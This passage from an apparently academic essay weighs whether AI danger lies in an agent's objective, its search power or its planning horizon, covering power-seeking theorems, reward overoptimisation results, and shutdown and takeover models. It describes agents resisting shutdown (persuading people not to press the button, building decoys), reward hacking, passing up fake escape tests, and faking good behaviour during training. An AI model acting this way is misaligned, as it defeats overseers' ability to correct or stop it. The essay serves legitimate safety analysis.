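Thorstad's other two objections concern the counting. In one, he replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. Each state might correspond to a different way of counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that going there is optimal under most reward functions.

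If the hall example had nine off states instead of one, the best of the twelve end states would be an off state in three quarters of cases as γ approaches 1. If we believe the count, we can make most agents shut down by giving them more ways of being off, and the danger is easy to fix. Replying that a sensible agent would see the nine off states as much the same and value them alike means giving up the assumption the count depends on.

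Defenders of the theorems could say that the differences between the three rooms usually matter to an agent's goals, whereas the differences between the nine kinds of sleep don't. An agent that makes things, for example, will care whether a room contains a factory, but hardly any goal depends on how many sheep a switched-off computer has counted. That seems plausible to me, but it is an assumption about the content of goals, and the theorems were supposed to hold without one.

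The remaining objection is that facts about shuffled goals tell us little about actual agents. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of values favour a crime, but his chance of committing one hasn't changed. Similarly, an agent with decent training data and some ability to learn values might reliably prefer being off to harming people, however many other arrangements of its values are possible.

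This is the most damaging of the three objections, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They note that some arrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. The GPT-2 run shows that an engineer can reverse a system's values with a single mistake, so Thorstad's robber isn't always as remote as he suggests. But one accident doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce any of the arrangements, or even close to it. To show that, we would need evidence about how training goes wrong in practice.

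### Even odds between any two plans

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. This means that every possible world has the same expected value to the agent, that a world's value is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and that we can't infer how much the agent values one world from how much it values another. Gallow then asks which choices become more likely under these assumptions.

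In a one-off decision between any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is acquiring vast resources and the other is learning to dance the Macarena. Gallow also lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome. An agent devoted to calculating digits of π may not want to stop to turn humanity's atoms into computers, even if the computers would be useful later.

The hall example shows how this can be true without contradicting Turner and colleagues. If we ignore the moment spent in the hall, the agent is as likely to prefer shutting down as going to any one room, but three times as likely to prefer the best of the three rooms to shutting down. Gallow finds the same effect in a game where an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. Waiting is much more likely on the first day because most of the available plans begin with it.

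This bias towards choices that allow more choices later is one of three that Gallow accepts. Another favours acts that leave less to chance. The third favours keeping one's present desires, because an agent that changes them hands later decisions to someone with different tastes. (Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

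Gallow denies that any of the three amounts to a general drive for survival or resources. A bias towards having more choices, for example, can favour a one-in-six risk of death. An agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which, if it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more plans, so a randomly motivated agent that chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

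The biases can also work in opposite directions. In a comment on an earlier draft, Gallow pointed out that more plans involve seeking power than not, which makes such plans more likely to be chosen, but that they also leave more to chance, which makes them less likely to be chosen. Gallow didn't know which effect would be larger. A choice can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely overall. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

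Something can also be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Becoming a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but to him the money isn't worth the effort. Sharadin makes a related point in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means for an act to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the frightening conclusion.

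### When more power is hard to define

Tarsney replies to both critics by trying to save the part of the idea that is true. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are assignments of probabilities to outcomes. In the simplest case, the agent gains new options and keeps all its old ones. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the new position extends the range in every direction, as a large sum of money might, almost any agent will choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

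Survival nearly fits this definition. A living agent can do nothing, which has roughly the same effect on the world as being dead, but it can also do other things. Most real choices fit less well because they open some possibilities and close others.

Tarsney proves that no measure can both rank every pair of positions by power and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose, for example, that there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each.

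We can't say which of two positions gives an agent more power, or which it will seek, without knowing something about its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, does better in the first position, where it can expect 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, does better in the second, where it can expect 1/2 instead of 1/3.

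The problem shrinks as the power on offer grows. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked with certainty, so no position could be better for it, whatever its goals, and almost absolute power would be nearly as good. Tarsney argues that if future agents have a good chance of getting such power, we can predict that most would be tempted to try, unless they already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a great deal by trying. If they live in a world of many competing powers, where seeking control is risky and means giving up other things, we can predict much less from this argument.

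Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely" matters less here because, as Tarsney remarks, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be enough to worry about. But power in this sense needn't come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and they come into conflict when they want different toppings and stop deferring to each other.

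### What each view can fairly take from this

We can vary the search and the horizon in the hall example while keeping the objectives random. Suppose the agent knows about only one or two of the three rooms, and the rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the probability that shutting down is the best option the agent knows of.

| Rooms the agent knows about | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ close to 1 |
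|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |

In the bottom row, a longer horizon alone halves the chance of shutdown, which is some evidence that the danger lies in the horizon. Elliott Thornley's theorems on shutdown also depend on how patient the agent is. But in the top row a longer horizon makes no difference, because the agent knows of only one thing to do with the extra time.

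The table weakens the content view less than it appears to, because its percentages describe our ignorance of the agent's goals. Any particular agent in the hall has particular rewards, which determine what it does once its search and horizon are fixed. People who blame the objective can cite the theorems to argue that designers must choose goals carefully, since safe goals are a minority of the possible ones in these environments. But the theorems don't show that designers will choose unsafe goals. Someone with good evidence about which goals training produces should rely on that evidence rather than on the share of possible goals that are safe.

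The search view combines two ideas, and the theorems support only one of them. Finding more options makes an agent less likely to shut down, as the right-hand column shows, but insisting on the best option rather than a good enough one does not change how often it shuts down.

It may still greatly affect what happens afterwards. The theorems cover only how many objectives lead an agent into the hall. They don't measure how much damage it does in the room it chooses. In the factory town, that damage depended on when the agent stopped.

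## Is the danger in how hard and how widely the agent searches?

The basic case for blaming the search is that the factory agent, even with its faulty objective, would have done the town some good if it had stopped early. But search power includes both strength and breadth, and an agent can have one without the other. Strength is how far the chosen plan scores above a typical plan, and breadth is the range of plans the agent can consider. A chess program searches hard among a few dozen legal moves, while a toddler alone in a kitchen searches weakly among almost everything the room allows.

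### Measuring strength and breadth

The simplest kind of search to measure is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Researchers measure the strength of this search by its KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of chosen answers departs from the model's ordinary answers. (The GPT-2 team's penalty used the same quantity.) For best-of-n it is

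log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. To see why, let x be the share of ordinary answers that score lower than a given answer. That answer wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection makes it n·x^(n−1) times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers. Among those, log x averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

The divergence is 0 for a single answer, 1.4 for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. These values are the same whether the model is writing poems or plans for running a power station, so the divergence doesn't measure breadth.

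Divergence is also an imperfect measure of strength. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to score better, needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. They advise against using divergence to compare methods.

Breadth of search has no standard formula. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively reach. That range depends on the size of the agent's network, how long it trains, what it observes and what actions it can take. Most of these also affect the strength of the search, so changing the available actions is the cleanest way to vary breadth separately from strength.

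### The tiger and its teeth

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes the boldest case that the danger lies in search. It imagines a language model that lacks most of the features safety arguments warn about. The model has no wants and no memory between questions, and it can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would ask the model for ideas, ask it for code to carry out each one, and run the code.

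The owner sensibly doesn't run the program. If the owner did, it might crash or flood a shop with orders. In the worst case, some of the ideas would improve the program itself, and it would become a self-improving agent. Yet the model had no goal of creating an agent. Training had made it good at answering questions, and a program that builds an agent is a very good answer to a question about getting paperclips quickly. If the owner forbade the model to call itself, it could recommend calling another model. Turner attributes the danger to how easily such systems can be redirected, whereas the essay attributes it to how good their answers are.

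One commenter objected that agency and optimisation power aren't independent on any reasonable definition. The commenter argued that a system has to think while carrying out a plan as well as while making it, so it is misleading to imagine a simple mechanism executing a finished plan. The essay's author replied that the model in the story produces its steps one at a time, and that finding a good next step is still different from taking it.

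The commenter seems right about difficult tasks. Building a factory means dealing with surprises, and a system that copes well with them has most of what we mean by agency. But this doesn't save the owner, because the program supplies the missing loop of acting and checking.

The story is weaker in assuming that a strong search would rank the self-calling program highest. Training can teach a model to rank such answers low, as GPT-4o's refusal of the cancer task suggests, and the danger then depends partly on the objective.

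Another commenter pointed out that an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is highly optimised and harmless. The author agreed, but attributed this to the task being narrow. So even on the author's account, a strong search is dangerous only when it is also broad.

### Goodhart's law, with numbers

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Selection alone can produce this effect. Suppose half the available plans are good, worth +1, and half are bad, worth −1. The agent sees only each plan's score, which is the plan's worth plus an unrelated random error. It keeps the highest-scoring plans and carries out one at random.

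The table compares thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. Thin-tailed errors are rarely much larger than usual, and here they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. With heavy-tailed errors, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value gets larger. Here they follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom.

| Plans the agent keeps | Share that are good, thin-tailed errors | Share that are good, heavy-tailed errors |
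|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 1 in 10 | 87% | 80% |
| Top 1 in 100 | 95% | 63% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 98.6% | 51% |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 50% |

If the errors have thin tails, a plan needs a score of about 8.1 to reach the top 1 in 10,000. A bad plan needs an error above 9.1 to score that high, which is about 70 times rarer than the error above 7.1 that a good plan needs. If the errors have heavy tails, the required score is about 71, and the error a bad plan needs is only 5.5% rarer than the one a good plan needs. A high score is then almost no help in telling good plans from bad ones.

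*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the results in both columns, under some technical conditions. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, expected true value falls back to its average as selection gets ever harder. If the errors are independent and thin-tailed enough, expected true value keeps rising for as long as there are better plans to find. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that we shouldn't optimise too hard in the first case but can go "full speed ahead" in the second.

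"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the result in the right-hand column. The agent gets the same 50% it would have got by picking a plan blindly, so the search was wasted but did no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak version of Goodhart's law. In the strong version, optimising the measure makes the outcome worse as judged by the true goal.

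The strong version can arise when the errors depend on the plan's worth, as they did in the factory town, where a higher score meant a dirtier river. Thin-tailed errors don't prevent it in that situation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which harder selection drives the goal's expected value towards its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the error has a thinner tail.

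Selection can also be useless without heavy tails if the proxy's error depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true value has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad plans exactly, but its error on plans within one standard deviation of average has a standard deviation of 2. A plan that scores 6 is far more likely to be a mediocre plan with an error of about three standard deviations than a superb plan six standard deviations above average, so the hardest selection returns mediocre plans.

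These results count against the general claim that the danger lies in search power. In the left-hand column of the table, a stronger search makes a bad choice less likely, even though the proxy always has some error. The two columns differ in the shape of the errors, which is a property of the objective.

### The overoptimisation experiments

Gao and colleagues showed that searching harder against a reward model often stops helping. Kwa and colleagues later examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly thin-tailed. If the errors were also independent of quality, searching harder against such models should keep helping.

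Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its labels for 90,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold model's score changed.

The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Under the formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. For example, if the score peaked at 19 answers, the whole gain would be gone by about 8,100.

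This is good evidence that a stronger search can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one. Another result fits the search view less well. When Gao and colleagues used a language model five times larger, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed. A better proxy, however, led to better gold scores. Gao and colleagues suspect that the proxies had learned features, such as length, that correlate with quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones.

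*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured performance using GPT-4's judgements instead of the gold score.

Pan and colleagues studied agents that act over time. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, an Atari flying game and insulin treatment for diabetes. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Five of the nine proxies led to poor true performance, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. In the traffic simulation, small networks slowed the other cars a little to let one merge, while larger networks blocked the ramp, as the cars in *Correlated Proxies*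 did.

Four of the proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and only one of these led to poor true performance. The other five measured something different from the true goal or measured it in too few places, and four of these led to poor true performance. The split is not exact, because training longer on one of the misweighted proxies counted as harmless also lowered the true score. Modest errors in the weights also did little damage in the factory town compared with leaving the river out of the objective. The same increase in search power can therefore be harmless or harmful depending on what is wrong with the objective.

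Larger networks probably increase strength and breadth together. Pan and colleagues came closer to testing breadth alone when they fixed the network size and let cars choose their acceleration in finer steps. The proxy score stayed about the same, but the true score fell. This is some evidence that more options can do harm even when they don't improve the proxy score, although the cars gained only finer versions of their old options and no new kind of action.

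### Searching at the moment of use

The newer experiments mostly concern test-time search, where a trained model spends more computing power on each question. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer each question up to 512 times and used a reward model to pick one of the answers. The questions had known answers, so they could check the results without a gold model.

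| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | At n = 512 with a penalty for unusual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

By the end of the fall on BigBench-Hard, the reward model was rejecting nearly every right answer. For the last column, the researchers compared just as many answers and changed only the score, subtracting a penalty for answers unlike the model's typical ones. This recovered much of the loss, and on school mathematics it beat the best result without the penalty. The extra answers therefore did harm largely because the reward model scored unusual ones wrongly.

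Theory also supports this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which overoptimising an imperfect proxy inevitably makes results worse. But *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a more cautious selection method doesn't get worse as n grows. The decline therefore comes from using best-of-n with a flawed scorer, not from looking at more answers alone.

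How much search can a proxy stand? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to the number of comparisons, M, used to train it. If K is the largest divergence the designers allow, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds log M, searching harder brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. To test the part of the law that concerns M, the researchers used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and much smaller proxies, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score.

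The gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. So designers can't count on making a much stronger search safe just by collecting more judgements of the same kind. But the law also implies that no amount of search is excessive in itself, since the useful limit depends on how much the proxy has learned about what people want.

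All of these experiments measure worse answers or worse traffic, which fall far short of catastrophe, so the argument that strong search leads to catastrophe still rests on theory. Marklund and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed outcome-based objective is catastrophic in a capable enough agent. They also prove that, under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results with the same objective. This result is the strongest theoretical support for the search view, though the right amount may be hard to find in practice, especially if real systems change as suddenly as the traffic agents did.

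### Why was AlphaGo harmless?

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016. In the second game it played a move that its own model of human play gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Choosing such a move with certainty is a divergence of 9.2 from human play, compared with 5.2 for the best of 512 answers. The two figures are measured from different baselines, so the comparison is loose, but AlphaGo was clearly searching very hard, and it put nobody in danger.

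AlphaGo is enough to refute the idea that strong search is dangerous by itself. But it also had an exact reward in its favour, because the rules of Go settle who has won, and a narrow search, because it could only place stones on a board with 361 points, pass or resign.

We can see which of these mattered by imagining AlphaGo confined to the same board but given a flawed reward. It still would not have hurt anyone. If someone had reversed the reward's sign, as happened with GPT-2, AlphaGo would have become superhumanly good at losing. If it had been rewarded for capturing stones, it would have played greedy, bad Go.

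Something like this happened on a small scale in AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee. AlphaGo couldn't calculate the final result of most positions, so its search relied on learned estimates of who was winning. After a surprising move by Lee, those estimates overstated AlphaGo's chances for several turns, and it lost the game because of this error, even though its search was very strong.

Suppose AlphaGo's reward stayed the same but its search widened to include sending emails, moving money and running code on other computers. The reward would still record wins perfectly, but the program would be like Omohundro's chess robot, with reasons to bribe its opponents and stop anyone from switching it off. The narrowness of AlphaGo's search therefore explains its harmlessness better than the content of its reward does.

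People who blame the objective can fairly reply that once bribery is possible, "win the game" leaves out something people care about, so the reward is no longer exact. An objective that was right about every possible action would make a broad search safe too. But nobody knows how to write one, and AlphaGo's designers didn't need to, because AlphaGo could only make moves on the board, which affected almost nothing else people care about. Its record is therefore not evidence that a good objective would be enough for an agent that can act beyond the board.

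A language model is less confined than AlphaGo, even though it only produces text. People follow written advice and computers run written code, such as the paperclip program, which was also only text until somebody ran it.

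## Is the danger in how far ahead the agent looks?

AlphaGo was limited by time as well as by the board. Its reward depended on who won the game, so nothing that happened after the last move could affect it. With an email account and a bank account it might have bribed an opponent, but money that arrived after the game would have been no use to it. People who blame the horizon think the danger starts when an agent cares about results so distant that gathering power first is worth the delay.

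### Four things called a horizon

Researchers use the word "horizon" for at least four quantities, and arguments about AI risk often switch between them. The preference horizon is how far into the future outcomes still count in the agent's objective, and γ and T set it in the decision rule. Planning depth is how many steps ahead the agent works out the consequences of its actions. Episode length is the period over which training adds up reward. Task horizon is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

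A coding agent might train on one-hour exercises, think about five edits ahead, and have an even chance of finishing a job that would take a professional three days. We still wouldn't know whether it cares about anything that happens after it hands in the code. It might want only to pass the tests, or it might want the company that uses the code to be thriving in 2050.

An agent can have a long preference horizon without planning far ahead. AlphaGo's objective depended only on how the game ended, although its search rarely reached the end. People also save for retirement without forecasting their seventies in detail.

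The argument for blaming the horizon is about the preference horizon. The agent needs only enough planning depth to notice that power would help, which may be very little. Episode length matters indirectly, as one influence on what a trained system comes to care about.

### What task horizons measure

Task horizon gets the most public attention. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's horizon is the estimated length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), put the doubling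 time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

These figures measure the difficulty of tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, rather than how far ahead a model's goals extend or how long it works. AI agents that succeed at a task typically finish it several times faster than people do, so a model might get through 27 hours of human work in an afternoon. Quantity alone doesn't lengthen the horizon either. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out.

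Task horizons also vary with the kind of task, while a preference for the future presumably wouldn't. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes, but this is little evidence that the model gives less weight to later outcomes when making coffee than when coding.

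Even as a measure of difficulty, the scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A rising task horizon matters for safety in another way, because it is evidence of what an agent could accomplish if it cared about the distant future. An agent that loses track of its work after an hour can't carry out a plan that takes a week, whatever it wants.

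### Power takes time to pay off

An agent that seizes power by acquiring computers, money or influence spends time on this now and benefits only later, when it uses them. Carlsmith therefore lists an "adequate time horizon" among the conditions for the usual kind of AI takeover. The agent has to care about consequences far enough ahead to get the power and then use it for whatever it wants. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if doing so might help in principle.

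Suppose an agent scores 1 at every step by doing its job. It could instead spend k steps on a takeover, scoring nothing, and then score 10 at every step forever. If T is unlimited, the job is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the takeover is worth 10γ^k/(1 − γ), so the takeover is worth more whenever 10γ^k is greater than 1.

| Discount factor γ | Longest takeover that beats doing the job |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 steps |
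| 0.9 | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 229 steps |
| 0.999 | 2,301 steps |

These numbers hold only if the takeover is certain to succeed. If it had a 50% chance of success, and failure meant the agent scored nothing from then on, the limit at γ = 0.99 would fall from 229 steps to 160.

The table also shows why it is hard to name a safe preference horizon. An agent with γ = 0.9 wouldn't gain by attempting a takeover that needs 200 steps, but a more capable agent with the same γ would if it could do it in 20. Carlsmith likewise says that the horizon required depends on how fast an AI can get and use the power, though he still expects the worst kinds of takeover to require a fair amount of patience.

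A fixed end date limits the agent differently from a discount factor. If nothing after step 100 counts, a takeover that needs 100 steps is worthless no matter how large the prize is. With discounting alone, a large enough prize can make up for any delay as long as γ is above zero.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article co-written by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, bases a policy argument on long planning horizons. It concerns "long-term planning agents", which choose between plans by how well they expect each to serve a goal over a long period. The main example is an agent that learns from reward and plans far more effectively than people. If people might withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to take away their control over it when it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term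 planning agents with other kinds of goals have a similar incentive to escape human control.

They also doubt that testing would reveal the danger. To learn whether such an agent would escape if it could, testers would have to give it either a real opportunity to escape, which is dangerous, or a fake one, which a capable agent might recognise and pass up. They conclude that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

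The argument doesn't require anyone to know exactly what the agent wants, which is an advantage over arguments about faulty objectives. But it also assumes that the agent plans much better than people do, so the danger comes from a long preference horizon combined with a powerful search. An agent that cared just as much about the next century but planned badly would cause minor problems at most.

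### What patience adds

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the most exact account of what a longer horizon changes. Thornley considers an agent that knows it has a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Three theorems describe what the agent will do if its preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C).

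The first theorem covers cases where the agent loses nothing by interfering with the button and doesn't mind having interfered. The agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what would happen after shutdown. Either way, interfering makes the result it prefers more likely. The agent has to think only one step ahead for the theorem to apply.

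According to the second theorem, a useful agent will usually have a preference of this kind. Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. When two lives are the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. Say it is indifferent between 4 facts in a short life and 3 in a long one. It must then prefer 4 facts in a long life to 4 in a short one, because it prefers 4 facts to 3 when both lives are long.

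Interfering with a shutdown button normally takes time and resources, but the third theorem shows that an agent may do it anyway. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which requires little patience. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down right after finding today's 50 facts or sits idle for a day first. Then it will give up today's 50 facts if that lets it avoid tomorrow's shutdown and find 101. More patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown.

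If the agent discounts at a steady rate, the most it will give up for those 101 facts is 101γ, which is about 51 facts at γ = 0.5 and 91 at γ = 0.9. The difference is much larger when the button puts an endless run of such days at risk, since the limit is then 101 facts at γ = 0.5, 909 at γ = 0.9 and 9,999 at γ = 0.99.

Thornley thinks that an agent with no patience would be nearly useless. It would choose every action for its score at the next step, and to us it would seem to be flailing wildly. Greater patience makes an agent more useful but also makes it willing to sacrifice more to interfere with the button. Whether this is dangerous depends on whether people can make interfering cause the agent a greater loss than it is willing to accept.

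Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request could change an AI's preferences too, because the request is a warning that carrying on may lead to disaster, and an agent that cares at all about what people want may dislike ignoring it. Thorstad accepts that AI systems, like his dog, won't always do what we want, but he thinks causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning is far more extreme than ordinary disobedience.

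Thorstad doesn't discuss the theorem about patience, but his objection affects how we should read it. A patient agent will make sacrifices to keep people from pressing the button if it prefers to stay on, or to get someone to press it if it prefers to be off. The agent's objective determines which outcome it pursues, and its patience determines how much it will sacrifice. If a request to shut down does change what the agent prefers, a longer horizon could make it go to more trouble to shut itself down.

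Thornley doubts that we could rely on such a preference. Trainers can penalise an agent for blocking the button, but it may learn to avoid only the methods they penalised. It could still talk people out of pressing the button, or build a decoy. A patient agent is also more willing to spend effort looking for methods its trainers overlooked.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) that, like some of Turner and colleagues' results, needs γ close to 1. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the right behaviour during training, and conclude that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar situations. Thorstad rejects this assumption much as he rejects the counting of shuffled goals. Here again, the argument for danger needs an assumption about which objectives training produces as well as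 a long horizon.

### Does looking further ahead pay?

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that long-range planning would give an AI much of an advantage. They distinguish jobs by how we evaluate the results. Other people can assess an engineer's design on its own merits, but nobody can assess a chief executive's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. They expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

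They argue that the real world is chaotic, so beyond some point in the future, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. If forecasting errors doubled every day, for example, measurements a thousand times more accurate would give only about ten more days of useful forecasts. A chess program, by contrast, can benefit from a plan justified only by searching an enormous tree of moves and replies.

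Barak and Edelman think the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by AIs with short-term goals. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They see little evidence that the all-AI firm would win. They think most of AI's power will come from systems with only short-term goals, which by design can't have the goal of taking over the world.

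The claim that intelligence matters less in long-range jobs has been supported with Swedish men's scores in army entrance tests. Those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above average but earned only a third as much. But in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest companies, so intelligence may matter in that job after all. The scores also cover only the human range, and the worry is about systems well outside it.

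Chaos limits the value of deep planning, but it doesn't shorten the preference horizon. An agent that cares about the next century and can't predict it has good reason to collect things that will be useful however events turn out, much as people save money because they don't know what they will need. So unpredictability could make power more attractive to the agent and any particular plan for getting it more likely to fail. The argument that chaos makes agents safe is therefore better support for thinking a takeover would be difficult than for thinking an agent wouldn't want one.

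Even the difficulty of a takeover is uncertain, because it might not require elaborate long-term planning. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking and many kinds of technical work, all of which they count as short-term. An agent with a long-term goal could pursue it through a series of such jobs, checking after each one whether it had gained money or computers.

### Where long-term goals could come from

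If the most useful AI needs only short-term goals, perhaps nobody will build AIs with long-term ones. Carlsmith partly agrees. He sees no strong argument that AIs that optimise over unlimited time would be commercially useful, and he thinks many tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. But some customers will want AIs for longer tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio.

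An AI could also acquire a long horizon that its designers neither intended nor expected. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns to be harmless and interprets this as minimising harm even in the distant future.

Training might not correct such a mistake, because many long-term goals lead to good behaviour during training. Suppose each episode lasts an hour. A model that cares only about its score for that hour will do the work well, but a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in 2050 may do it equally well, because it expects its trainers to alter it if it doesn't. Training by score can't separate two models that score the same.

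This explanation requires the paperclip model to already have the long-term goal, understand that it is in training and plan accordingly. Until it can do all that, caring about 2050 is likely to distract it from the exercise and lower its score, so training will tend to weaken the goal. Short episodes therefore make short preference horizons more likely but don't guarantee them. How reliably they produce short horizons depends on whether a model develops long-term goals before or after it understands its situation well enough to protect them.

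A group of systems can also pursue a long-term project even when none of its members has long-term goals. The imaginary paperclip program discussed earlier would work this way, because its loop keeps running even though the language model it calls retains nothing from one question to the next.

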